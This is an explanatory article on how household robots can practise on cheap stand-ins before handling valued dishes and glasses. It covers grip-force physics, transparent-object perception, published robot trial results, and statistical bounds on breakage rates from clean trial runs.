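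Much of the practice may take place on customers' clothes. On a Physical Intelligence page about the two companies' work together, Weave says that businesses in the Bay Area already use earlier versions of its robots to fold laundry. It says folding is hard partly because clothes differ in size, fabric, colour and shape. New Atlas describes buying Isaac 0 as closer to helping a company test and fine-tune its machine than to owning an independent home robot. If Weave learns from its customers' laundry, it gets a wider variety of clothes than any single wardrobe could provide, but the owners bear the risk of damage.

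How often the robots work without help is also a poor guide to how gently they treat clothes. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports that a Weave robot running one of Physical Intelligence's models worked without help 92% of the time at a dry cleaner's, but this figure does not cover the condition of the clothes. Remote specialists can untangle a sleeve when the robot gets stuck, but they are unlikely to notice a pulled thread through its cameras. For now, the owner has to check for damage when putting the laundry away.

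## Practice dishes, porcelain and glass

Shops sell plastic wine glasses and plates made of melamine, a hard plastic, in the same shapes and patterns as glass and porcelain ones, so tableware is the easiest part of a home to copy for practice. But it is easy to choose the wrong copy. A melamine plate can look like porcelain and weigh half as much, and practice with opaque cups doesn't prepare a robot to find a clear one. Robots can now load dishwashers and pick up many transparent objects, but the published results include very little about how many dishes they break.

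### Plates and glasses compared

The plate weights below are rough calculations for a flat disc 26 cm across, using typical densities and assumed thicknesses. The wine glass figures and descriptions of breakage are also only typical.

| Item | Rim thickness | Weight | Force to hold it level by the rim | How it tends to break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melamine plate | 3 mm | 240 g | 13 N | Usually survives a fall, but can crack on a hard floor |
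| Cheap earthenware plate | 6 mm | 640 g | 35 N | Chips at the edge or breaks into large pieces |
| Porcelain plate | 4 mm | 510 g | 28 N | Chips or cracks without bending first |
| Wine glass | 1 mm | 150 g | Not held this way | The rim cracks, the stem snaps or the bowl shatters |

The forces are several times the weights because of leverage. A plate's weight W acts at its centre, at a distance R from the rim, but the gripper's fingertips may reach in only a distance L. When the robot holds the plate level, the lower fingertip acts as a pivot, and the upper one has to press down on the rim with at least

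F = W × (R − L) / L.

With R = 13 cm and L = 2 cm, the force needed is 5.5 times the plate's weight. A robot that has learned from melamine plates that 15 N is enough will let a heavier porcelain plate tip and spill any food on it.

Thick earthenware causes the opposite problem, because the robot gets used to pressing harder than porcelain requires. Porcelain's thinner rim may also be weaker. For the same material, the bending load a rim can withstand grows with the square of its thickness, so a 4 mm rim withstands only about 44% of the load a 6 mm rim does. Porcelain is usually the stronger material, which partly offsets this. Even so, a cheap porcelain plate is better practice for handling good porcelain than a cheap earthenware one.

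The robot can avoid the leverage by turning an empty plate upright, as it has to for a dishwasher rack. Friction then carries the weight, as it does with a cup. At a friction coefficient of 0.3, each finger has to press the porcelain plate with about 8.3 N. If water and washing-up liquid halve the coefficient, the force doubles to about 17 N. A wet melamine plate needs only 7.8 N at the lower coefficient, less than dry porcelain, so practising with one doesn't reproduce the grip that wet porcelain needs. These coefficients are illustrative, but an owner can measure the real one by repeating the tilting-board test described earlier with a wet, soapy plate.

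### Why a depth camera misreads clear glass

Many robots see with an RGB-D camera, which records a colour and a distance for each point in the image. Xie, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *HDCNet* that most depth sensors that emit their own light rely on surfaces scattering it back. Clear glass lets the light through and bends it, and a shiny surface reflects it away from the sensor. The camera then records no distance or a wrong one.

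The wrong distance often belongs to whatever is behind the glass. A stereo depth camera, for example, compares two images taken from slightly different positions. If a point shifts by d pixels between the images, its distance is

Z = f × B / d,

where f is the focal length in pixels and B is the gap between the two lenses. Suppose f is 600 pixels, B is 5 cm, and a cup stands 60 cm away in front of a tiled wall at 75 cm. An opaque cup shifts by 50 pixels and the wall by 40. If the cup is clear, both lenses mostly see the wall through it, so the software may match the tiles and report about 75 cm. A gripper sent to that distance would knock the cup over.

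A common remedy is depth completion, in which a neural network uses the colour image to fill in missing distances and correct false ones. Fu, Shao and colleagues (2026) note in *MIR-Depth* that these predictions can still be wrong by a few millimetres along thin rims and by tens of centimetres where the glass bends light strongly. Their method had an average error of 6.8 mm on a large set of images of real transparent objects, compared with 8.0 mm for the best other method they tested. An error of that size matters little when a gripper closes around a tumbler 7 cm wide, but it is several times the thickness of a wine glass's rim.

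A robot that practises only on opaque cups always gets good distance readings, so it never practises working without them. Clear plastic is a good substitute for glass here. Acrylic bends light almost as much as ordinary glass (the refractive indices are about 1.49 and 1.52), so a clear acrylic tumbler should disrupt the camera's distance readings in much the same way, and it is less likely to shatter. Crystal bends light more than either material. Cut patterns add reflections, so if the good glasses are cut, the practice tumbler should have a similar pattern.

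The background during practice also matters. *TransDex* (2026) presents a system that handles transparent objects with a many-fingered hand, combining touch with reconstructed point clouds. The paper attributes the weakness of colour images to the outlines of transparent objects, which are easily confused with a complex background. An acrylic tumbler is therefore an easier test in front of a bare wall than among other tumblers on a draining rack.

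### How well robots handle transparent objects

Better depth readings can make a robot much more likely to pick up transparent or reflective objects. Xie and colleagues had a robot arm try to pick up nine such items, five times each. It succeeded in 7 of 45 attempts with the camera's own readings and in 34 of 45 after depth completion. Most of the items were bottles, and none were drinking glasses. The results column is labelled HTMNet, the name of another network, so it is not entirely clear which version the team tested.

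In *Masked Depth Modeling for Spatial Perception* (2026), a robot hand grasped a transparent cup in 12 of 20 attempts with raw depth readings and in 16 of 20 with corrected ones. It could not grasp a clear storage box with the raw readings, but succeeded in 10 of 20 attempts with the corrected ones. The robot also used colour images, which may explain why it often grasped the cup despite poor depth readings.

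Grasping without a depth sensor has had mixed results. The robot in *MG-Grasp* (2026) works out shapes from four colour photographs. It succeeded in 35 of 40 attempts in ordinary tabletop scenes but in only 11 of 20 with transparent objects, for which its designers had not specially adapted it. The most encouraging result comes from *TransGraspNet* (2026), whose robot grasped transparent laboratory ware in 91 of 100 attempts (48 of 50 in simple scenes and 43 of 50 in harder ones).

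Robots do much worse at tasks that need more precision. In *StereoPolicy*, Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested robots on hanging up plastic, steel and glass cups, with 20 attempts for each material. Their own policy learns to compare the two images from a stereo camera directly, without first calculating distances.

| What the policy receives | Plastic cup | Steel cup | Glass cup |
|---|---|---|---|
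| One colour image | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Colour and depth | 11 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Stereo pair | 15 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

The glass cup was entirely missing from the depth camera's data. The stereo policy did better with every material, but it still failed in 17 of 20 attempts with glass. Success with a plastic cup is a poor predictor of success with a glass one, and a cup that misses its hook may fall to the floor.

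### Making plastic look like glass

Practice with a plastic cup can carry over to a ceramic one. In a pouring task in *FOCI Policy* (2026), a robot trained with a yellow plastic cup then used a white ceramic cup without further training, though this example covers only one pair of cups. The robot's policy uses the objects' shapes to predict how they should move relative to each other, so a change of colour matters little. The same approach could struggle with clear glass because it gets the shapes from point clouds.

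Another option is to alter the recordings after the practice is over. Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *M3A Policy*, film a demonstration with an object of one material and then use an image generator to repaint the object in others, such as white plastic as glass. The recorded movements stay the same. In a simulated test of picking up a cube, these repainted recordings improved results for every material:

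| Training | Glass cube | Ceramic cube | All materials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 7.5% | 10.6% | 11.3% |
| Materials drawn by the simulator | 21.3% | 21.3% | 21.9% |
| Repainted demonstrations | 27.5% | 33.1% | 34.4% |

Li and colleagues also report an average improvement of 58.03% across three tasks with a real robot. In simulation, the robot still failed to pick up the glass cube nearly three times out of four.

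With repainting, an owner could use one set of recordings with a plastic cup in place of practice with glass, steel and porcelain. But repainting changes only how the cup looks. The recorded movements are still those of someone handling light plastic, including how fast they lift the cup and how firmly they put it down. Unless someone altered the depth images too, a robot that uses a depth camera would first encounter the missing and false distances that glass causes when it handled the real glass.

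### Loading the dishwasher and washing up

By 2019, the Toyota Research Institute was studying reliability by having a robot load a dishwasher. Tedrake, in *TRI Taking on the Hard Problems in Manipulation Research*, describes a factory arm with a two-fingered gripper that sorted mugs, plates and cutlery from a sink into a dishwasher for hours at a time. It slid one finger under a plate to pick it up from a stack. The team did nearly all its development in simulation. Software generated mugs of random shapes, from espresso cups to wide coffee mugs, and varied the materials and lighting. It ran tests overnight to find situations in which the robot failed.

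Tedrake asks what an owner would think of a robot that broke one dish a week. If a household loads 20 items a day, that robot handles 139 of 140 without breaking them, a success rate of 99.3%. By this standard, 91 successes in 100 trials with laboratory ware is far from good enough, even if only some of the failures would have broken anything.

In his other example, the robot throws away an unbroken mug that a child painted for her father, because it doesn't recognize it as a mug. The Toyota robot moved anything it couldn't classify as a mug, plate or piece of cutlery to a discard bin. Handmade and inherited pieces are the most likely to have unusual shapes, so the practice set should include a few odd mugs from a charity shop. The robot should also leave unfamiliar objects where they are.

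*Kitchen Robot Case Studies* (Guo, 2023), a master's thesis from Carnegie Mellon University, gives fine china, some of which never goes into a dishwasher, as one reason for teaching a robot to wash dishes by hand. Eight depth cameras recorded a person washing dishes in a laboratory kitchen. A program divided the recording into moments when the hand made contact with an object, kept contact and let go. The robot then moved the object through the same positions relative to the tap and the sink.

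Guo tested the robot in the laboratory and in a home kitchen. It had to turn on the tap, pick up a dish, rinse it, put it down and turn off the tap. The new objects included a plastic bowl, a cup with a handle (the original had none) and a spoon in place of a fork.

| Kitchen and objects | Picking up | Rinsing | Whole sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, familiar objects | 80% | 80% | 40% |
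| Laboratory, new objects | 80% | 40% | 20% |
| Home, familiar objects | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| Home, new objects | 60% | 60% | 20% |

The robot completed the whole sequence as often at home as in the laboratory, and new objects halved its success rate in both. Judging by the percentages, each row probably covers only about five runs, so halving means one success instead of two. A low success rate over the whole sequence is expected when each of its five steps sometimes fails. In the first row, the steps' success rates multiply to about 46%.

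Half of all failures came from misjudging where an object was or which way it faced. Another 8% occurred when the robot dropped a bowl that had become too heavy with water. The program had recorded positions and contacts but not forces, so it could not account for the extra weight. A 300 g bowl that collects half a litre of water weighs 800 g and needs about 2.7 times the grip force. Practising with a dry bowl of any material won't prepare a robot for the added weight.

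The robot's equipment can also change its grip. Guo covered the gripper with a rubber glove to keep it dry and fitted longer, angled fingers so that the robot's hand didn't block the water. A rubber glove grips wet glaze differently from bare fingertips, so the robot should wear the same glove in practice as it will for the good china.

### What companies say about breakage

Sunday Robotics, a California company, makes the clearest claims about fragile tableware. According to its *ACT-1* (2025), the company's wheeled robot Memo cleared a table and loaded a dishwasher on its own, handling objects that included wine glasses, ceramic plates and metal cutlery. The company counts 68 interactions with 21 objects and says the robot can hold two wine glasses in one hand without breaking them. It also tested table clearing in rented holiday homes that were new to the robot, but mentions only cutlery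 and plates in those tests.

Unlike most of the methods described so far, Memo's training relies on people wearing a sensor glove while they do household tasks, many of them in lived-in homes. Software converts the recordings into training data for the robot. Sunday says that ACT-1, the model behind the dishwasher demonstration, trained on no robot data. If so, people did the practising, and the robot didn't have to break anything to learn. The glove has the same shape and sensor layout as the robot's hand, so it might also record how firmly people hold a glass, though Sunday doesn't specify in its announcement what the sensors measure.

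eWeek's *Meet Memo, the Robot That Does Real Chores* reports a claim by Zhao, one of the company's founders, that Memo broke no wine glasses in more than 20 live demonstrations. This is encouraging, but as with pulled threads in laundry, 20 trials can't rule out occasional damage, and even one broken glass in every seven sessions would just about fit the claim. The claim also covers only wine glasses, and demonstrations for visitors probably use glasses and a table that the company has chosen.

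Sunday's newer results, in *ACT-2 Preview* (2026), cover laundry but not dishes. The company again gives its own figure, a 99.1% success rate in 785 attempts at folding clothes, and names laundry as the first skill to meet its reliability standard. Sunday plans to trial robots with families in autumn 2026, and owners who take part would be sensible to ask how many dishes the robots break per thousand handled.

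When Physical Intelligence launched π0, its first general model, it ranked clearing a table and folding a shirt among the most difficult engineering problems. This supports caution but doesn't help an owner estimate the risk to a particular plate.

### A practice object for each skill

No single practice object suits every part of handling tableware. The recommendations below follow from the experiments and calculations above, but nobody seems to have tested them together.

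| Skill | What has to match | For a porcelain plate | For a wine glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating | Gloss, pattern, transparency | A plate with a similar glaze | A clear acrylic glass |
| Grasping | Weight, rim thickness, friction | A cheap porcelain plate | A cheap glass of similar size and thickness |
| Carrying | Weight, balance, contents | The same plate, empty and with dry rice on it | The same glass, empty and half full of water |
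| Placing on a hard surface | Weight, hardness, tendency to chip | A porcelain plate that is already chipped | A cheap glass with a similar stem |
| Washing | Wet friction, weight of trapped water | A cheap glazed plate or bowl with washing-up liquid | A cheap glass with washing-up liquid |

Plastic is most useful at the beginning, when the robot still drops things often. The robot can learn the route from the table to the dishwasher with melamine plates, without leaving broken pieces to clean up after each mistake. The acrylic glass stays useful longer, because the robot can practise finding it in different light and against different backgrounds without risking real glass.

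Once the robot has to grip, put down or wash a plate, a cheap real one is better for practice than even a very realistic plastic one. If the robot lets go a centimetre too early, porcelain makes a sharp noise and may chip, so the owner can tell that something went wrong, whereas melamine lands with a dull tap and looks the same afterwards. The owner should mark any existing chips beforehand and check the rim for new ones after every few dozen attempts. A folded towel under the plate is sensible at first, but the robot must eventually practise without it, or it may learn that dropping a plate the last centimetre is harmless.

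The best practice plate may be a damaged one from the same set as the good ones. It has the right weight, glaze and rim, and a chip on one side hardly affects how the robot holds the other. The chip may make it crack sooner than an undamaged plate would, so if it survives, that is slightly better evidence that the robot's handling is safe.

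## Deciding when the robot may handle the valued object

If a robot has handled a few hundred practice cups without an accident, that record puts an upper limit on how often it is likely to break one, but the limit is higher than most people would guess. The limit also applies only to cups like those the robot practised on, so it may not hold for the good china.

### What a clean run proves

Suppose the robot breaks a cup with the same probability p each time it handles one, and no attempt affects the next. The chance of n clean trials in a row is then (1 − p)^n. The highest breakage rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean run is the one that would produce such a run 5% of the time:

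(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is above about 30.

If the robot breaks nothing during practice, the 95% upper bound on its breakage rate is about three divided by the number of practice attempts. Drug researchers call this the rule of three and use it for side effects that no patient in a trial has had. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, it first appeared in the medical literature in 1975.

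As with the 300 folds in the laundry example, 300 clean trials leave a breakage rate of up to 1%. For a robot that handles cups once a day, that means 3.65 expected breakages a year, and any one cup in daily use would have only about a 3% chance of lasting the year. If the robot handles the cup k times a year and the owner accepts a yearly risk r, the number of clean trials needed is

n = k × ln 0.05 / ln(1 − r).

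| Handlings a year | Clean trials for a yearly risk below 10% | Clean trials for a yearly risk below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 300 |
| 12 | 340 | 3,600 |
| 52 | 1,500 | 15,500 |
| 365 | 10,400 | 109,000 |

At 100 trials a day, 109,000 trials would take three years. A company with 1,000 robots that each handle 20 dishes a day would complete them in under six days, so the manufacturer can collect this evidence much more easily, provided it records every breakage. The owner's easiest option is to let the robot handle the good cup less often.

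The bound is a worst case, so a robot with 300 clean trials may well fail much less than 1% of the time. But the bound can be too optimistic if the owner runs the test badly. Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, warn against testing until enough good results have come in, and against letting conditions change between trials, for example as the sun sets. They advise fixing the number of trials and the starting positions beforehand.

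Restarting the count after each breakage is an easy mistake. A robot that breaks 1% of cups has only a 5% chance of completing its first 300 trials without a breakage, but if the owner keeps restarting, it will produce a clean run of 300 after about 1,900 trials on average. If one cup breaks in a planned series of 300, the right response is to finish the series and accept a higher upper bound on the breakage rate, about 4.7/n, or 1.6%.

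Undetected damage also makes the record look better than it is. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking, of any claim that no harm occurred, how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they followed, and for how long. For a cup, a thorough search would include looking for hairline cracks under a bright lamp. The number of cups also matters, because one unusually strong cup could survive 300 trials that would have cracked a weaker one from the same box.

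Even if no practice cup breaks during the test, the result puts an upper bound only on the breakage rate of the practice cups. The bound also holds for the valued cup if that cup breaks no more often than they do, which is uncertain. Suppose the robot's peak grip force is normally distributed with a mean of 5 N and a standard deviation of 1 N. A practice cup that withstands up to 15 N would almost certainly survive 300 trials, but a valued cup that withstands only up to 7 N would break in about 2.3% of grasps, or one in 44.

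Practising on a variety of objects doesn't remove this problem. If the robot has handled 30 kinds of cup ten times each, but only one kind is as thin as the valued cup, only ten of the 300 trials are directly relevant. Ten trials without a breakage are still consistent with a breakage rate of up to 26%.

### Measuring how close the robot came

Counting clean trials treats a 5 N squeeze the same as a 7.9 N squeeze, even if the cup breaks at 8 N. Recording the peak force in each trial shows how close the robot came to breaking the cup. The readings could come from a force-sensing block like those described earlier, or from a simulator that records damage.

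Suppose 30 grasps average 5 N with a standard deviation of 0.5 N, and the cup breaks at 8 N. Counting breakages only puts an upper bound of about 10% on the breakage rate. But the breaking threshold is six standard deviations above the average, so if the forces follow a normal distribution, fewer than one grasp in 100,000 would reach it, even allowing for the small sample. To keep the yearly risk below 1% with daily handling, the breakage rate must be no more than about one in 36,000. Thirty measured grasps would therefore be enough to meet this standard, while counting would require 109,000 trials without a breakage.

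Almost all of this gain depends on assuming that the forces stay normally distributed far beyond the range the owner has observed. Without an assumption about the shape of the distribution, the best general guarantee is that the chance of a force at least six standard deviations above the average is no more than one in 37, and even that requires knowing the average and standard deviation exactly. Extreme forces are probably more common in robots than a normal distribution predicts, because an occasional camera error can lead to a grasp unlike all the others.

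Vincent and colleagues assume no particular shape for the distribution of a measured score. They bound the whole distribution because a policy with a good average can still have a long tail of bad attempts. This is useful for judging ordinary performance but too imprecise for rare breakage. With the standard inequality, which they tighten, 300 trials leave an uncertainty of about seven percentage points, so counting clean trials gives a better bound on the breakage rate.

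A more dependable reason to measure force is that the owner can reuse the readings for a different cup. If all 300 peaks stayed below 6 N and the good cup can withstand at least 8 N, then none of those grasps would have crushed it either. This comparison doesn't need a normal distribution, but it assumes that:

- the robot will grip the good cup with the same force, which is likely only if its weight and surface are similar
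- the owner knows a force that the good cup can safely withstand
- the sensor is fast enough to catch a brief peak
- the cup will break from squeezing and not from a fall or a knock against the tap, which grip force does not measure.

### Correcting cheap trials with a few real ones

Robotics researchers face a similar shortage of real trials. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), a paper on comparing robot policies, reports that practical constraints often limit manipulation tests to 10 to 60 trials. Researchers can run far more trials in simulation, but the results can be wrong. Several recent methods use a few real trials to correct the results of many simulated ones. The same mathematics could apply to correcting the results of many trials with practice cups using a few with porcelain.

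SureSim, the method of Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, runs some trials twice, once in reality and once in a matching simulation. In its simplest form, the estimate of the robot's real score is

(average of N extra simulated scores) + (average of real minus simulated score over n pairs).

If the robot averages 0.88 in simulation and 0.80 in reality across 60 pairs, the correction is −0.08. If it averages 0.90 in 2,000 extra simulations, the estimate of its real average is 0.90 − 0.08 = 0.82.

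The team tested this with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and two policies that picked up an object and put it on a plate or in a box. The robot received partial credit for a grasp and full credit for completing the task. With 60 real objects and 700 extra simulated ones, the width of the 90% confidence interval for one policy's average score fell from 0.187 to 0.16. Getting the same precision without simulation would have taken over 25% more effort on the real robot for that policy, and over 20% more for the other.

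That is a modest saving for a lot of simulation, and it depends on how well simulated and real scores correlate. The correlation was 0.72 for the first policy and 0.59 for the second. When the team restricted the second policy to three easier starting positions, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and simulation saved nothing.

A different paper with the same main title, *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), uses a similar correction in MetaFine, its system for testing delicate manipulation. It assigns about 90% of the permitted error to the difference between reality and simulation, presumably because that difference is estimated from so few real trials.

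Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, adjust the size of the correction to how well the two kinds of score agree. With n real trials, k extra simulated ones and a correlation of ρ, the variance of the estimate falls to this fraction of what the real trials alone would give:

1 − (k / (k + n)) × ρ².

With a very large number of simulations, the fraction is 0.19 if the correlation is 0.9, so about a fifth as many real trials are enough. If the correlation is 0.5, the fraction is 0.75. Luo and colleagues tested the method on self-driving cars and a four-legged robot. The method's confidence intervals are less trustworthy when there are few real trials, because it estimates the variance from those trials. Badithela and colleagues found signs that such intervals can miss the true value more often as simulations are added.

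| Method | What it guarantees | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Counting clean trials | The breakage rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence | Independent trials under the same conditions |
| Vincent and colleagues | A lower limit on the success rate, or a limit on the whole distribution of a score, at a chosen confidence | The same |
| Badithela and colleagues | An interval that contains the average real score at a chosen confidence, even with few trials | The real trials are a random selection from the cases of interest |
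| Luo and colleagues | A more precise estimate of the average, with approximate intervals when real trials are few | Real and simulated scores correlate |

The two methods that use simulation estimate an average, which can be good even when the breakage rate is unacceptable. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that rare, extreme results also need measuring but are not their focus. More simulation alone wouldn't solve this, because only real trials can reveal that a cup breaks for a reason the simulator leaves out. Without further assumptions, even 60 real trials with no breakages can't rule out a breakage rate of up to 5%.

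With household objects, practice cups could take the simulator's place. Suppose the robot grips practice cups 2,000 times, with an average peak force of 5.0 N. It then grips 20 spare porcelain cups from the valued set, along with a practice cup in the same position as each, and its peak force averages 0.6 N higher on the porcelain. The corrected average for porcelain is 5.0 + 0.6 = 5.6 N. Nobody seems to have tried this, but it would be an easy way to find out whether the robot grips the two kinds of cup differently, and it shouldn't require breaking any of them.

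### Learning about danger where failure is cheap

The statistical methods test a finished policy, but a robot that keeps learning on the good china needs safeguards while it learns. One safeguard is to use what it learned about accidents during practice.

Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, trained a separate neural network, the safety critic, to predict how likely each possible action is to end in failure. The simulated robot first practised an easier task in which failures were acceptable. If I(s) is 1 when the robot has already failed in situation s and 0 otherwise, the critic learns a risk Q that satisfies

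Q(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) × γ × E[Q(s′, a′)].

Here s′ and a′ are the next situation and action, E is the average over possible outcomes, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later failures count for less. An action is therefore risky if it tends to lead to situations where the next actions are risky too.

On the harder task, the robot considers several actions, discards any whose risk, as predicted by a critic, is above a threshold ε, and chooses among the rest. If every action exceeds ε, it takes the least risky one. A four-legged robot that had practised walking at 0.3 m/s fell in about 5% of cases while learning to walk at 0.4 m/s, and about three times as often without the critic. A five-fingered hand that had to turn a cube dropped it less often with this method than with any other, but performed the task better without the critic.

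Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the robot's risk stays below the threshold during learning, but only under four assumptions. The critic's predictions must be correct, practice must cover the situations that arise later, a safe action must always exist, and any action that can cause a failure must do so with a probability above ε. A robot moving from plastic to porcelain could easily violate the second assumption, and rare breakages violate the fourth. The 5% and 20% thresholds that the team compared in a navigation task are also far too high for a good cup. To enforce a limit of one in 36,000, the critic would have to distinguish risks that would hardly ever produce a failure during practice.

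Cautious Adaptation in RL (CARL), which Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020), in *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, proposed, responds more directly to unfamiliar objects. The robot practises in many simulated environments that differ in some property, such as the size of a ball. Several neural networks learn to predict what each action will do and whether it will end in catastrophe. In a new environment, the robot scores each plan A as

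R(A) − λ × g(A),

where R(A) is the predicted reward, λ sets the degree of caution, and g(A) adds up the share of networks that predict a catastrophe at each step. If the networks disagree about an unfamiliar object, even a minority that predicts an accident lowers the plan's score. The robot also updates its predictions of movement as it gains experience with the new object.

In one test, a simulated hand had to rotate two balls in its palm. It practised with balls that varied by about 4% in size and then tried six sizes, the largest about 7% bigger than any in practice. CARL dropped fewer balls at every size than a similar method without the caution term, and earned more reward at five of the six. A version of CARL that avoided plans that might bring a low reward, rather than plans that might end in catastrophe, dropped more balls than both of the other methods. This is further evidence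 that breakage needs its own penalty or label during practice.

Caution may not prevent failure when the new object differs too much from the practice objects. In one task, the robot practised balancing poles 0.4 to 0.8 units long on a cart. With poles of 1.5 units or longer, nearly every attempt failed, though CARL delayed the failure. A cautious robot can avoid an accident only if a safe alternative exists and the robot has learned enough to find it.

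### Staging failures for a real robot

Both of those experiments took place in simulation. Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Aware RL*, tested a related method on a real arm. For each task, people steered the robot to make three sets of 40 to 80 recordings:

1. successful attempts, from which the robot learned the task
2. recoveries from situations that were close to failure
3. deliberate failures of the kinds the robot was likely to cause by itself.

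Making all three sets took 30 to 60 minutes. A network learned from the successes and failures to predict, a few steps ahead, whether the robot's next actions would lead to an accident. The robot then practised by trial and error, and a separate recovery policy took over whenever the predicted risk was too high.

Over 50 practice attempts at each of three tasks, the method reduced failures by an average of 73.1% compared with the same learning method without this protection. In one task, the robot pushed an object that was only assumed to be fragile to a target behind a wall, and any collision with the wall counted as breaking the object. The team counted the steps at which a failure occurred, so the reduction in broken objects could have been larger or smaller.

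For a household, the recordings of deliberate failures are the most interesting part. Somebody has to knock a cup against the tap or let it slip, so cheap cups are ideal. Thirty minutes of staged accidents might protect a good cup better than thirty more minutes of successful practice, because a robot that has seen only successes has little to learn danger from. The network would still need to recognize the same danger when the cup is porcelain. The team's robot also had no sense of touch, so it couldn't learn that it was squeezing too hard.

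A reduction of 73% is also not enough to make handling safe. If ordinary practice would have broken ten good cups, about three would still break. The evidence supports using these methods to save practice objects, and perhaps to reduce the risk further after a robot has passed a strict test, but not to replace that test.

### Letting the owner mark what is valued

A robot can't tell which cup matters most from its shape or price. In Tedrake's dishwasher example, the mug that a child painted for her father would be worth nothing in a shop. An owner may never have liked an expensive vase. Only the owner knows which objects matter most, and members of the same household may disagree.

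Science News' *This robot learned not to mess with other people’s stuff* describes a robot that learns who owns what from statements and its own observations. If somebody tells it not to touch several objects that belong to particular people, it infers a general rule. This helps it respect ownership but is much less useful for judging value, because an heirloom and a chipped mug may have the same owner. A robot that generalizes from "don't touch this teapot" might avoid every teapot, or everything on the same shelf. No published study seems to have asked people which of their possessions they would forbid a household robot to touch.

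The simplest solution is for the owner to mark objects directly, for example by showing them to the robot's camera or putting a machine-readable sticker underneath. The robot then has to recognize the object every time. If it fails to recognize a forbidden cup in 1% of daily encounters, it will pick up that cup three or four times a year.

Listing what the robot may touch is therefore safer than listing what it may not. With a list of permitted objects, the robot leaves an unrecognized heirloom where it is, and most errors only mean that somebody has to put away an old mug by hand. New objects also remain off limits until the owner adds them to the list.

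The more closely a replica resembles the valued cup, the better it prepares the robot's vision, but the more easily the robot could mistake the valued cup for the replica it is allowed to handle. The owner should keep the valued cup in a closed cupboard during practice. A sticker on the replica's base won't help unless the robot can read it before lifting the cup.

### Staged release, supervision and exclusion

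Once the owner has marked the valued objects, the robot can approach them in stages:

1. It completes a planned series of trials with expendable objects.
2. It handles spare or damaged pieces from the valued set, while the owner checks for new chips and, if possible, records the forces.
3. It handles the good piece that the owner would miss least, over a soft surface and with somebody watching.
4. It handles the other permitted pieces, at first only occasionally.

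Each stage tests a difference that the previous one left out, and an early mistake damages something less valuable than a later one would. However, clean trials from different stages can't be added together. A robot that has handled 300 plastic cups and 20 porcelain ones without breaking any has only 20 trials with porcelain, and its breakage rate for porcelain could still be as high as 14%. A software update can also change the policy, in which case the earlier trials tested a different one. Weave's laundry robot gets weekly updates, so its owner would need to repeat at least a short series of trials with old clothes after each update, or rely on the company's own tests.

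Supervising the robot's first attempts helps catch obvious problems, such as reaching for the handle at the wrong angle, but does less to prevent sudden accidents. A cup that slips 90 cm above the floor lands in about 0.43 seconds, and few people could notice the slip and catch the cup in that time. A thick mat on the floor protects the cup more reliably. If the supervisor has to step in, the attempt should count as a failure, because the robot might otherwise have broken the cup.

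Some owners may want to keep control for reasons other than the risk of breakage. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025), a study of robots that assist people at home, notes that designers often assume full autonomy is best, but that a highly autonomous robot can leave users feeling less in control. The robot could ask each time before handling a valued object, until the owner tells it to stop asking.

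**Permanent exclusion** makes sense when the robot's help is worth little compared with the object. Suppose breaking the object would cost the owner V, and each time the robot handles it saves effort worth b. Letting the robot handle it pays only if the breakage rate is below b/V. Since n clean trials allow a rate of up to 3/n, an owner who wants to be sure needs

n > 3V / b.

If the robot saves 50 cents' worth of effort each time it washes a $50 plate, 300 trials without damage are enough. For a teapot the owner values at $2,000, the robot needs 12,000 such trials. If no amount of money would make up for losing the object, no number of trials is enough, and the owner should wash it by hand.

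An excluded object is still at some risk if it stands next to things the robot handles. The robot's elbow can knock over a vase that its gripper would never touch, so the safest place for an excluded object is behind a door the robot doesn't open.
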